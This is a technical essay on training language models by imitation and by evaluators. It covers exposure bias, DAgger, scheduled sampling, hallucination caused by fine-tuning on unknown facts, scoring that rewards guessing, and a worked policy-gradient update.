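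Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on the kart game, with one lap of about 1,000 images per round. After 15 rounds the kart no longer fell off the track. They also trained a player for *Super Mario Bros.* to copy a planning program that had access to the game's internal state. A player trained only on the planner's demonstrations often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped from some distance away, so its demonstrations never showed how to get over an obstacle from right next to it. DAgger's later rounds included such situations, and the player it trained covered about 3,000 of a stage's roughly 4,250 units.

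The last experiment in the DAgger paper, reading handwritten words one letter at a time, was closer to text generation. A program that looked at each letter separately got 82% of them right. Adding the previous letter as an input, always the correct one during training, raised this to 83.6%. Using DAgger to train the program on its own predictions of the previous letter raised it to 85.5%. The gain was small compared with the driving results, probably because a wrong prediction affected only one of the inputs for the next letter, and each new image supplied fresh evidence. A language model also has fixed evidence in its prompt, but it generates the rest of its prefix itself.

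DAgger trains on the learner's own behaviour without comparisons, scores or a reward model, so reducing exposure bias doesn't require people to judge the model's output. But judging takes less labour. To apply DAgger to summaries, a labeler would have to read the model's unfinished summaries and write the best continuation of each, while judging a finished summary takes one decision.

### From steering to sentences

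In 2015, two teams tried to fix the problem in text without asking people for corrections. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues mixed the model's own words into its training prefixes in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015). For each token, a program randomly shows the model either the previous token from the human text or the one the model just predicted. Nearly all the tokens are human at the start of training. The model's share then rises on a fixed schedule, once its predictions are good enough to be useful.

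They tested this at Google on captions for photographs. The scores below measure how closely the captions resembled human ones, by two standard methods.

| Previous token in training | BLEU-4 | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| Always the human's | 28.8 | 89.5 |
| The human's or the model's (scheduled sampling) | 30.6 | 92.1 |
| The human's or a random word | 29.2 | 90.9 |
| Always the model's | 11.2 | 49.7 |

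Scheduled sampling helped, and Bengio and colleagues used it to win a captioning competition that year. But the row for random words shows that they gave more than half of the improvement in CIDEr and about a fifth of that in BLEU-4, although they have nothing to do with the model's own mistakes. Some of the benefit must therefore have come from making the model less dependent on the previous word. On a second task, working out the grammatical structure of sentences, accuracy rose from 86.5 to 88.1, but the training set was small and the researchers couldn't tell whether the method had reduced exposure bias or overfitting.

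Scheduled sampling also has a flaw that DAgger doesn't, because its target is always the next word of the human text, whatever the model has written. DAgger's expert looks at where the learner is before giving the right action. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a demonstration that reads "I took a long walk". If the model has so far written "I took a walk", the target for the fifth word is still "walk", so training pushes the model to write the word twice.

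Ranzato and colleagues at Facebook named the problem "exposure bias". Finding the right next word for every prefix a model might produce was impractical, so they scored whole outputs instead. Their method, MIXER, begins with ordinary next-word training. It then gradually lets the model write its own text and uses reinforcement learning to increase the finished sequence's score, which is based on overlap with a human reference. The ordinary training has to come first because, with 10,000 possible words and sentences of 10 to 30 words, a model that started at random would almost never write anything worth rewarding.

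MIXER beat next-word training on summarisation, translation and image captions, even when the competing model searched through ten candidate outputs at a time, which made that model at least ten times slower. However, MIXER trained the model on its own text and also trained it directly for the score that the researchers used to test it, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these two changes. RLHF has the same ambiguity, since it also changes both the source of prefixes and the objective.

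### What the SFT loss guarantees

The quadratic bound starts from a per-step error rate. Analyzing whole demonstrations instead gives a stronger result, which is more favorable to SFT on long answers.

Take first an expert with one definite action for each situation, and a learner that chooses from a list of $M$ possible policies, one of which is the expert's. The learner picks a policy that agrees with $n$ complete demonstrations at every step. Consider a bad policy on the list, one that would depart from the expert somewhere in a run with a probability above $p$. The chance that it agrees with all $n$ demonstrations is less than $(1-p)^n$, which is at most $e^{-pn}$. The chance that any bad policy on the list does so is at most $Me^{-pn}$. Setting this equal to a small probability $\delta$ gives

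$$p = \frac{\ln(M/\delta)}{n}.$$

With a million policies, 10,000 demonstrations and $\delta = 0.01$, $p$ is 0.0018, so with 99% confidence the learner will follow the expert exactly in at least 99.8% of runs. The formula does not include the number of steps, so if only the correctness of the final result matters, the expected loss from copying is at most 0.0018 whatever the task's length. If each step can add up to 1 to the loss, the bound is $0.0018\,T$, which grows in proportion to the length, as DAgger's bound does.

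This is consistent with the quadratic bound. For a policy to have the same chance of matching a longer demonstration throughout, it needs a lower error rate per step. In the worst case for compounding, a 0.18% chance of departing from the expert in a run of $T = 1{,}000$ steps corresponds to an error rate of 0.0000018 per step. Multiplying that rate by $T^2$ gives 1.8, the same as $0.0018\,T$.

People don't always write the same thing, so for text the argument has to compare probabilities. Let $K$ be the amount by which the model's average SFT loss on a whole answer exceeds that of a perfect model of the human writers. This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the writers' and the model's distributions over complete answers. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any outcome, such as a correct answer, differs between the model and the writers by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$. If $K$ is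 0.02 and the writers answer correctly 90% of the time, the model will answer correctly at least 80% of the time. This bound already includes the effect of any mistakes the model makes and continues from.

The guarantee requires a total score with a limited range and enough demonstrations for the size of the model class. The class must not need a separate rule for each step. It must also contain a policy that behaves as the demonstrators do, which is doubtful if they used information that the model lacks.

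The main difficulty with long answers is keeping $K$ small, because $K$ is a sum over tokens. An excess loss of 0.001 per token gives a $K$ of 0.1 for a 100-token answer and 10 for a 10,000-token one. For the shorter answer, the probability of success can differ from the writers' by at most 0.22. For the longer one, the formula gives a limit of 2.2, which guarantees nothing because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Guaranteeing a difference of at most 0.1 at that length would require an excess loss of 0.000002 per token. Copying a long chain of reasoning can therefore work without expert correction, but the theory is useful only if the copy is extremely accurate.

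### Measuring recovery in language models

In *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested directly whether a model's own prefixes harm its writing. They trained a language model on Wikipedia articles, then gave it the first 20 tokens of a real article, followed by a passage of 20 to 100 tokens that was either taken from human-written text or generated by the model. The model then added 20 tokens, which the researchers scored for quality and variety against real Wikipedia text. If exposure bias were serious, the model should have written clearly better text after human passages than after its own, and the difference should have grown with the length of the passage.

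The advantage was at most 1%, and on most measures it did not grow with length. People who rated the continuations from 0 to 5 also saw little difference. After passages of 60 tokens, quality averaged 3.61 with human text and 3.59 with the model's. Fit with the context averaged 3.93 and 3.80, although a poor context may itself have lowered the second figure.

These scores compare finished text, so they don't show whether the model's probabilities were right for each prefix. No one knows the true probabilities of human writing, so He et al. used a 16-layer language model in place of the human writers and trained a 4-layer model on its output. They could then look up the larger model's probabilities for what comes next after any prefix, including one written by the smaller model. The smaller model's predictions were at most 3% further from the larger model's after prefixes it had written itself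 than after prefixes the larger model had written. This gap was no bigger at 100 tokens than at 20.

They also damaged the prefixes deliberately. Shuffling the words of a human passage lowered the quality score of the model's continuation by 6 to 10%, depending on the passage's length. Replacing 30% of the words at random lowered it by about 10%. But the effect shrank as the model wrote more text after the damaged passage. He and colleagues called this self-recovery and suggested that it prevents errors from building up. Pomerleau's network needed artificial examples to learn how to return to the road, but a language model may learn to recover by training on ordinary text, which contains plenty of mistakes and abrupt changes of subject followed by normal sentences.

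Two features of these tests limit how far the result extends. First, they score the quality of Wikipedia-style text, which can be fluent and still false. If a model gives an officer the wrong squadron and then writes a good paragraph about that squadron, its quality score hardly drops, but the paragraph is useless as an answer to a question. Second, the results are ratios, so a given amount of extra error would look small if the model's error was already large. The 4-layer model matched the larger one poorly even on good prefixes, with a perplexity of 84 on real articles against the larger model's 24. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and lower is better.) He and colleagues acknowledged that exposure bias might be worse in other tasks. They also noted that a model that ignored context entirely would pass their tests easily, since its prefix would make no difference.

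Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) reached the opposite conclusion in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*. They analysed text generation as imitation learning, following Ross and Bagnell, and found that exposure bias makes errors accumulate, which lowers the quality of the text. They also explained that perplexity doesn't reveal this problem because developers calculate it on human text, where every prefix is human-written, so it measures only ordinary prediction error. Two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in how well they continue from their own words.

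Repetition is the clearest case of one error leading to another in text. Once a model has repeated a sentence, it becomes more likely to repeat it again, and each repetition raises the probability further. Such loops are most common when the program always chooses the most probable token. He and colleagues mainly drew tokens at random according to their probabilities, which makes loops less common, so the two results need not conflict. A model can recover from a clumsy phrase in an open-ended article and still fail to recover from a loop, or from a false statement on which the rest of its answer depends. The size of the problem depends on the kind of error and the purpose of the answer, so an average over Wikipedia articles is weak evidence of how much errors matter in a proof.

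### Long reasoning in 2026

A model that solves a mathematics problem may write thousands of tokens before its answer, and a wrong number near the start can make everything after it wrong. In *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue that standard SFT makes this worse because the model never has to deal with its own mistakes in training, so in use it continues as though every earlier step were right. They recommend weighting tokens that correct an error more heavily in the loss.

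SFT can teach a model some recovery from mistakes. He et al. found recovery in a model trained only on human text. Demonstrations of long reasoning also often include passages where the writer, usually a larger model, notices a mistake and goes back. But these passages show recovery from the demonstrator's mistakes, and a smaller model trained on them may make quite different ones.

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, studied exposure bias in student models that learn from a larger teacher model. The teachers were Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-120b, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Instruct after a round of SFT on the teacher's solutions. The researchers compared the student's next-token probabilities after its own partial solutions with those after the teacher's partial solutions. The difference grew as the solutions got longer, which they took as evidence of exposure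 bias.

Wang and colleagues then examined the teacher in the same way and found that its predictions also changed more as the student's text got longer. They call this reversed exposure bias. A teacher normally continues its own sound reasoning, so a student's flawed solution is unfamiliar input for it too. The teacher also gave the student's tokens lower probabilities than the student did. They concluded that a teacher's feedback on poor prefixes mostly discourages what the student has written without indicating anything better. This would be a problem for on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model scores the tokens of the student's own answers. It would equally affect DAgger, which relies on the expert knowing what to do in any state the learner reaches.

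These measurements are weaker evidence than they appear. Two correct solutions to the same problem can take different routes, and a model's predictions after each will then diverge as the solutions get longer, even if neither contains a mistake. The lower probabilities are also unavoidable, because a model's average log probability on text drawn from its own distribution is always at least as high as any other model's, by a basic property of the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Even an excellent teacher would show this pattern. A more direct test would be to let the teacher finish the student's partial solutions and measure how often it reached the right answer.

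Their training experiments are more informative. They use a method called MOTAB, in which the student writes a solution step by step while the teacher calculates how probable each step is. The threshold for accepting a step is lower where the teacher is uncertain, since several continuations may then be reasonable. When a step falls below the threshold, the program looks back for the point where the probabilities dropped most sharply, because a mistake's effects may appear only several steps later. The teacher then continues from just before that point. Each training example contains the student's solution up to the rejected step, a word such as "However", and the teacher's correction. The student learns from these examples by SFT.

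The table shows each model's percentage of correct answers, with Qwen3-32B as the teacher. AIME is an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, and each model attempted them eight times. MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems.

| Training examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher's own solutions (standard SFT) | 21.3 | 24.2 | 70.6 |
| MOTAB | 34.2 | 31.7 | 85.6 |
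| MOTAB, teacher corrects without going back | 30.8 | 27.9 | 82.8 |
| MOTAB, student's rejected steps removed | 32.1 | 29.6 | 83.6 |

The improvement over standard SFT is large, and most of it seems to come from training on text that begins as the student's own solutions do. In the version in the last row, the examples contain no visible errors or corrections, only a sound beginning by the student and a continuation by the teacher. That version still produced 87% of the improvement on MATH-500, so explicit examples of recovering from errors added little. On AIME 2024, the rejected steps made a difference of five correct attempts out of 240, which could be chance. Going back before correcting made a slightly larger difference of eight attempts.

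With gpt-oss-120b as the teacher, the gain over SFT was smaller on AIME 2024 (from 43.3% to 47.1%) but larger on AIME 2025 (from 37.5% to 47.5%). Standard SFT worked much better with this teacher, so the choice of teacher mattered more on AIME 2024 than addressing exposure bias did.

Reversed exposure bias did not prevent on-policy distillation from working. In a separate test with smaller models, one such method scored 32.9% on AIME 2024 and 79.2% on MATH-type problems. MOTAB scored 33.8% and 79.0%, and SFT scored 18.8% and 69.0%. If the teacher's feedback on the student's prefixes had been mostly noise, the on-policy method should have done much worse. Wang and colleagues prefer their own method, MOTAB, partly because it needs less memory and works with models that tokenize text differently.

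Their theoretical account also exaggerates the danger by stating that the distance between the student's and the teacher's distributions over whole solutions can grow with the square of the length. If the student and teacher differ by at most $\varepsilon$ per step on the teacher's prefixes, the probability that their solutions differ anywhere is at most $\varepsilon$ times the number of steps. The square appears only when one counts all the bad steps that may follow the first difference, and that count doesn't matter for a problem with a single final answer.

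### Backtracking and actions that can't be undone

A model that can backtrack can correct an error instead of carrying it through the rest of the task. In the earlier table, a 10% chance of recovery at each step reduced the bad steps in a 1,000-step task from 368 to fewer than 10. So learned backtracking should weaken compounding considerably, provided that the model notices its errors. If it checks its work by repeating the same faulty reasoning, it is no more likely to catch an error at the end of a long solution than in the middle. Backtracking reduces the effective time horizon but doesn't make the first error less likely, because the error rate $\varepsilon$ still depends on how well the model reasons from sound prefixes.

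Language models increasingly work as agents, which act through tools such as a browser or a command line and read the results before the next step, so their prefixes contain the consequences of their actions as well as their own words. For example, an agent that edits the wrong file will see error messages that an expert's demonstration would never have produced, just as the camera on Pomerleau's van would record the edge of the road from an angle that its driver avoided. An agent that has learned to restore the file loses only a few steps, but a sent email or a database deleted without a backup is not easy to reverse. In DAgger's bound, $u$ is small for the edited file and may be as large as the rest of the task for the deleted database. A model can withdraw a line of algebra by writing "However", but an agent also needs practice in avoiding actions from which no expert could recover.

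## When the demonstrator and the model differ in ability or knowledge

The guarantee for copying whole demonstrations assumes that the model can behave as the demonstrators do, but demonstrators often have skills or knowledge that the model lacks. A model may also be capable of things that no person can demonstrate. These differences would cause problems even with unlimited demonstrations and no exposure bias.

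### Skills the model lacks

Paul Christiano's essay *Against mimicry*, on Arbital, describes a person showing a robot how to stack blocks. The person succeeds in 95% of trials, taking about 3 seconds. In the other 5%, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can reproduce the person's failures almost exactly.

By several natural measures of similarity, the robot copies the person best if it fails every time. The SFT loss is one of them. If $p_{\text{fast}}$ and $p_{\text{fail}}$ are the probabilities that the robot stacks quickly and that it fails, the average loss is

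$$-0.95 \ln p_{\text{fast}} - 0.05 \ln p_{\text{fail}}.$$

The formula has no term for slow stacking because the person never stacked slowly. Suppose the robot's limits keep $p_{\text{fast}}$ at 0.001. If it fails in all other trials, the loss is 6.56. If it fails in 5% of trials and stacks slowly in the rest, the loss is 6.71, so training favours the robot that fails more often. If we scored 1 point for a finished stack and 0 for a collapse, the slow robot would average 0.95 and the failing one 0.001.

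For a language model, the equivalent of stacking quickly might be an expert's two-line proof. A small model that could prove the same result in twenty lines may learn from such demonstrations to write two lines that look like a proof but include a step it can't make correctly.

This thought experiment treats slow and fast stacking as unrelated. In a neural network, training on one behaviour usually makes similar ones more likely, so fast demonstrations might teach some slow stacking, although nothing in the loss implies that they will.

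A model trained on a score has the same problem if the score measures resemblance to a person. In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano considers a program that learns a video game by reinforcement learning. A classifier guesses whether a person or the program is playing, and the program is rewarded for being taken for a person. Suppose the person sometimes collects a star, which the program can't learn to do. The classifier may learn to tell them apart by whether the player collects a star. The program then keeps trying to collect stars and may end with very few points, even if it could have matched the person's score by playing differently.

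Christiano proposes that the person adapt. The player examines the classifier, finds the rule about stars and stops collecting them. The classifier then has to find another difference, and the process repeats. The person stacking blocks would take 10 seconds. Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* turns this into a general procedure in which the person and the machine each try to look like the other, but the person always completes the task.

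The procedure can teach only what the person and the machine can both do in the same way. For example, a person who can only walk cannot demonstrate movement to a machine that can only crawl. The person also has to understand what the classifier responds to, which takes more work than an ordinary demonstration. A related post, *imitation and justification*, concedes that imitating a person may be harder than solving the problem, and that it isn't clear when the person's help will be enough. Scoring the result is simpler, and Christiano called it a sensible response, although he hoped to avoid some of the risks of maximising a score.

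### Facts the model lacks

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible false statements hallucinations.

SFT can encourage a model to make up facts even when every demonstration is true. Suppose contractors look up people's birthdays and write the correct date each time. For a person the model has never read about, it minimizes its expected loss by spreading its probability evenly over the 365 dates, which gives a loss of $\ln 365 \approx 5.9$. If it put half its probability on "I don't know", every date would be half as likely and the loss would rise by $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The model should say "I don't know" in this case, but the contractors never needed to say it because they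 could look up every date.

Gao (2021) makes the general point in *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated* that a model copying someone with more information has to guess the missing information and then act as confidently as if it had seen it. For example, a person who is good at mental arithmetic rarely uses a calculator, so a model that copies this person will use one too rarely. Conversely, a model that knows more than the demonstrator can end up looking up things it doesn't need, because the demonstrator did.

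John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the argument widely known in a 2023 talk. As The Decoder reported, his example was a question asking for the name of the Han Solo spin-off film. If the model learned the name in pretraining, a demonstration that answers *Solo* teaches it to state what it knows. If it didn't, the same demonstration teaches it to give a title even when it doesn't know the right one. Contractors could write "I don't know" for some questions, but they can't see which facts the model has, and answering this way when the model does know teaches it to withhold information.

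Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, concluded that truthful answers require reinforcement learning. He limited the argument to questions that a model answers from memory, excluding creative writing and tasks such as summarising, where the facts are in the prompt. Scoring an answer doesn't require knowing what the model knows. If made-up answers usually lose points, the model can learn to decline questions it tends to get wrong. Scores can only reinforce "I don't know" if the model sometimes says it, so Goldberg suggested teaching the phrase by SFT first. Schulman similarly proposed using SFT to teach models how to express doubt and reinforcement learning to teach them when to do so.

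Whether it is better to answer or to say "I don't know" then depends on the scores. Suppose a right answer earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 3. With probability $p$ of being right, the expected score for answering is $2p - 3(1-p) = 5p - 3$. The table shows the better choice under two scores for "I don't know".

| Chance of being right | Expected score for answering | If "I don't know" scores 0 | If "I don't know" scores −3 |
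|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.5 | Answer | Answer |
| 70% | 0.5 | Answer | Answer |
| 50% | −0.5 | "I don't know" | Answer |
| 25% | −1.75 | "I don't know" | Answer |

If "I don't know" scores 0, answering is worthwhile only when the answer is more than 60% likely to be correct. Even a wild guess is worthwhile if "I don't know" scores −3.

Readers of Goldberg's essay raised two objections. The first was that Ouyang and colleagues had found fewer hallucinations in their SFT models than in their RLHF models. But they measured this on tasks such as summarising, where the model should use only information from the text it is given, so the result doesn't test the argument about memory. The second was that finetuning on a new fact may simply teach the model that fact, as pretraining does.

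### Testing whether new facts teach guessing

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using Google's PaLM 2-S and short factual questions such as where a place is or who founded a company. To find out what the model already knew, they had it answer each question 170 times, using ten different sets of worked examples as prompts. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly, and split known facts by how reliably it did. They then finetuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

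The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to give answers that matched its existing knowledge. When training stopped at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, it had learned few of the unknown facts, and removing them from the dataset made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had learned them all but lost some of its other knowledge. The table shows the percentage of test questions answered correctly, for training sets that each contained only one category.

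| Facts in the training set | All questions, stopped early | All questions, 50 passes | Facts the model had always got right, stopped early | The same facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right before finetuning | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Sometimes right | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

After 50 passes through facts it didn't know, the model missed nearly half of the questions it had always answered correctly before finetuning. Compared with training on facts it always got right, the model did better after training on facts it got right only some of the time, mainly because it became more reliable on others like them.

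Across all the mixed datasets, a straight line fitted the results well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u,$$

where $k$ and $u$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model had learned, each divided by the size of the dataset. If half the dataset is unknown, learning all of that half costs 4.15 percentage points. The effect also appeared, at less than half the size, on types of question that were absent from the training data.

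Finetuning on new facts can do harm, but it is less clear that the model learns a habit of guessing. New answers may instead interfere with old ones. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that, after a model learns a new fact, the words in that fact's answer become more probable even in unrelated contexts. The experiment by Gekhman and colleagues can't separate these explanations, because it counts any wrong answer as a hallucination. It also covers only one model.

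Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested the guessing explanation more directly with Llama 2 7B. In one experiment, they finetuned it on multiple-choice questions with options A to D. The correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over the four letters, while those to unfamiliar questions were always B or C, equally often. On new questions, the less familiar the subject was, the closer the model's predictions came to half B and half C. The model had learned how the answers to unfamiliar questions were distributed, and it used that distribution to guess. Interference between particular facts wouldn't produce this pattern.

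They used the same idea to teach the model to abstain. When they replaced the answers to unfamiliar trivia questions with "I don't know", the model gave this reply more often as new questions became less familiar. When they put the same number of "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen questions, its replies did not vary with familiarity.

Both teams thus used SFT to teach models to admit ignorance. Goldberg had thought this would be very hard because nobody knows what a model knows. A developer can estimate what a model knows by asking it questions, although Gekhman and colleagues made 170 attempts per question, or more than 15 million for their whole dataset. The next table shows what happened when they changed the labels in a dataset in which half the questions were unknown to the model, and trained with early stopping. The figures are percentages of all test questions, calculated from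 their results.

| Label for unknown facts | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |

The new labels cost about 7 right answers in every 100 questions and prevented about 35 wrong ones.

Matching a demonstration to the model's knowledge is harder for long answers. A biography may contain ten facts the model has learned and five it hasn't, so the right demonstration would leave out just those five. A score is easier to apply, since it can add points for each true statement and subtract them for each false one.

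Kang and colleagues tried this on biographies and plot summaries, again with 2 points for a true statement and −3 for a false one. A program that checks statements against reference texts was too slow to score every answer during reinforcement learning, so they used it to label training examples for a reward model. The reward model had the same problem with unfamiliar facts. When its training examples came from GPT-3.5, which had more knowledge than Llama 2 7B, they included true statements that the reward model had no way to recognise as true, and it learned to give high scores to unfamiliar claims in general. Kang and colleagues fixed this by training it on examples written by Llama 2 7B, whose statements on unfamiliar subjects were mostly false.

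| Training | True facts, biographies | True facts, plots |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's text | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward model trained on Llama 2's text | 64% | 80% |

When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an old puppet show, the SFT model described a small yellow dog living with a boy named Jimmy. The best model correctly said that the show featured puppets but wrongly called it a series of short films. The comparison favours reinforcement learning, because those models were trained for accuracy while the SFT model was trained only to copy reference texts. But the two reinforcement learning runs differed only in their reward models, so the choice of reward model accounts for most of the gain in both tasks.

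### When the evaluator rewards guessing

Kang and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning with the two sets of scores from the worked example. As questions became less familiar, the model abstained more often when "I don't know" scored 0, but guessed more often when it scored −3. Reinforcement learning can therefore also teach a model to guess, the fault that Schulman and Goldberg attributed to SFT.

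Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests reward guessing. These tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit. With 1 point for a right answer and 0 otherwise, the first of the two models that Gekhman and colleagues trained would beat the second by 43.0% to 36.3%, despite giving many more wrong answers. With 2 points for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know", the second would score higher, averaging 0.05 points per question against −0.85 for the first.

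Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question, giving 1 point for a right answer and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong one. Answering then has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds $t$. The penalty is 3 points at a threshold of 75% and 9 points at 90%. The scores of 2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one are equivalent to a threshold of 60%.

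Their argument is mainly about the tests that developers use to compare models, but a verifiable reward of 1 or 0 creates the same incentive in training. Human comparisons have a different weakness. If someone always prefers a right answer to "I don't know", and "I don't know" to a wrong answer, their choices show the order of the three but not how much better each is than the next. How confident a model should be before it answers depends on those differences. Schulman made a similar complaint about the reward models OpenAI was using in 2023.

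Guessing starts before SFT. Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining produces errors even when the training text contains none. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect the base model to be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays. Finetuning can reduce or increase this guessing, and current models still guess often. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75% of models' wrong answers expressed no doubt. Answers that did express doubt were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for those that didn't, so the doubts were somewhat informative but gave users little protection.

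### Skills the demonstrator lacks

The standard example of a task that people can judge but not demonstrate is the backflip that Christiano and colleagues taught Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. To demonstrate the flip, a person would have to control the force at each joint from moment to moment. The researchers instead compared 900 pairs of clips, and the robot learned to do one backflip after another, landing upright each time. With 800 comparisons, they also taught a two-legged robot, Half-Cheetah, to move forward on one leg.

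Each comparison provides at most one bit, so 900 comparisons contain at most 113 bytes of information, far too little to specify the movements. The robot found the movements by trial and error in the simulator, using the comparisons to identify which attempts were closer to a backflip. The experiment shows that judgments were enough to teach the backflip, but it doesn't show that demonstrations would have failed, because the researchers didn't try them.

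A simple argument shows in what sense demonstrations limit performance. Let $\mu$ be the distribution of the demonstrators' answers. The average SFT loss is lowest when the policy $\pi$ equals $\mu$, and then, for any score $R$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[R(y)].$$

A policy that copies the demonstrators perfectly scores as well as they do on average, so if they solve 70% of a set of problems, it does too. To score higher, the policy has to differ from the demonstrators' distribution $\mu$, which raises the supervised finetuning loss. If policies are instead scored by an evaluator that recognises correct solutions, the best policy solves every problem the model is able to solve.

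The limit applies to answers that a program draws at random from the model's probabilities. Suppose ten people answer a question, seven correctly and three with different mistakes. A model that copies them perfectly gives the right answer 70% of the time and each mistake 10% of the time. If the program instead always picks the most probable answer, it is right every time, and the model outperforms the average person it learned from. This averages out individual errors but not shared ones. If six of the ten believe the same myth, the program always answers with the myth. Picking the most probable answer also doesn't help with a backflip or an undiscovered proof, because there are no demonstrations to average.

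Demonstrators can also pool their knowledge. If doctors write the medical answers and lawyers write the legal ones, a model can learn to do better across both fields than any one of those doctors or lawyers. A developer can raise the limit further by keeping only the best demonstrations, but that already requires an evaluator to choose them.

The most far-reaching objection is that demonstrators can use AI themselves. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano suggested that one AI system could carry out basic movements while a person combines them into a complex task, and a second system could learn from the result. With a tool that made Hopper jump, tuck and land on command, a person might well demonstrate a backflip. The second system could then help with harder demonstrations, and so on. Christiano thought this process might take imitation far beyond human ability, but called it an open question.

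Someone still has to train the first assistant. For Hopper, jumping and landing are hard to demonstrate for the same reason the backflip is, so the assistant would probably have to learn them by trial and error, guided by a score. Most developers of language models can avoid this step by copying a stronger model, as the Allen Institute did for most of Tülu 3's demonstrations. The developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to copy, and can gain from assisted demonstrations only where a person and the model together produce better answers than the model alone.

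## How training with an evaluator works, and which problem each part solves

A demonstration supplies the exact tokens that training should make more probable. A score is one number for a whole answer, so a training algorithm has to turn it into changes in the model's probabilities. To do this, the algorithm has the model answer the same prompt several times and compares the scores.

### One update, step by step

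Suppose the prompt is "What is 4 + 2 × 5?" and, to keep the example small, the model has only four possible answers. It gives the right answer, 14, with probability 0.2. It gives 30, which comes from adding before multiplying, with probability 0.5, and it gives 13 and 40 with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1. One update goes as follows:

1. A program draws four answers according to these probabilities. Suppose they are 30, 14, 30 and 13.
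2. The evaluator scores them. Here it is a program that gives 1 point for 14 and 0 for anything else, so the scores are 0, 1, 0 and 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the average score, called the baseline, from each score. The average is 0.25, which leaves 0.75 for the right answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. Researchers call these differences advantages.
4. The algorithm changes the model's parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and answers with a negative advantage become less probable.

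With $A_i$ for the advantage of the $i$-th answer $y_i$, the parameters move in the direction

$$\sum_{i=1}^{4} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x),$$

where $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the direction that raises the log probability of $y_i$ fastest. This sum is called the policy gradient. In the example, let the model have one adjustable number per answer, with each answer's probability proportional to $e$ raised to its number. The formula then adds to each number the total advantage of that answer's draws. The table shows the result for a step size of 1.

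| Answer | Draws | Total advantage | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 (right) | 1 | +0.75 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 30 | 2 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 13 | 1 | −0.25 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

One update has more than doubled the probability of the right answer. Real updates are much smaller, and training makes thousands of them.

The baseline reduces the effect of chance in which answers the program draws. Suppose the evaluator gave 11 points to the right answer and 10 to each wrong one. The gap is still 1 point, so the advantages are the same as before. But if the algorithm multiplied by the raw scores instead, the probability of 13 would rise to 0.25 only because the program happened to draw it, and the probability of 40 would fall almost to zero because the program didn't. These chance effects cancel out over many updates, but each update would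 be far less reliable.

PPO, the usual algorithm in RLHF, estimates the baseline with a second network that is often about as large as the policy. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which needs less computation because its baseline is the group's average score, as in the example. GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the scores. A right answer counts for more when right answers are rare. DeepSeek, the Chinese company that developed R1, sampled 16 answers per question. If one of the 16 is right, its advantage is 3.9 and that of each wrong answer is −0.26. If eight are right, the advantage is 1 for each right answer and −1 for each wrong one.

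A real answer has many tokens, and its log probability is a sum over them, so each answer contributes

$$A_i \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t}).$$

Apart from the factor $A_i$, this is the step that SFT would take on the same answer, so the policy gradient is like SFT on the model's own answers, with good answers counting positively and bad ones negatively. The model wrote every prefix in the sum, so the mismatch behind exposure bias is gone. The sum also uses no demonstrations. The program must be given the answer, 14, but nobody has to show the model how to work it out. In RLHF, the reward model supplies the scores.

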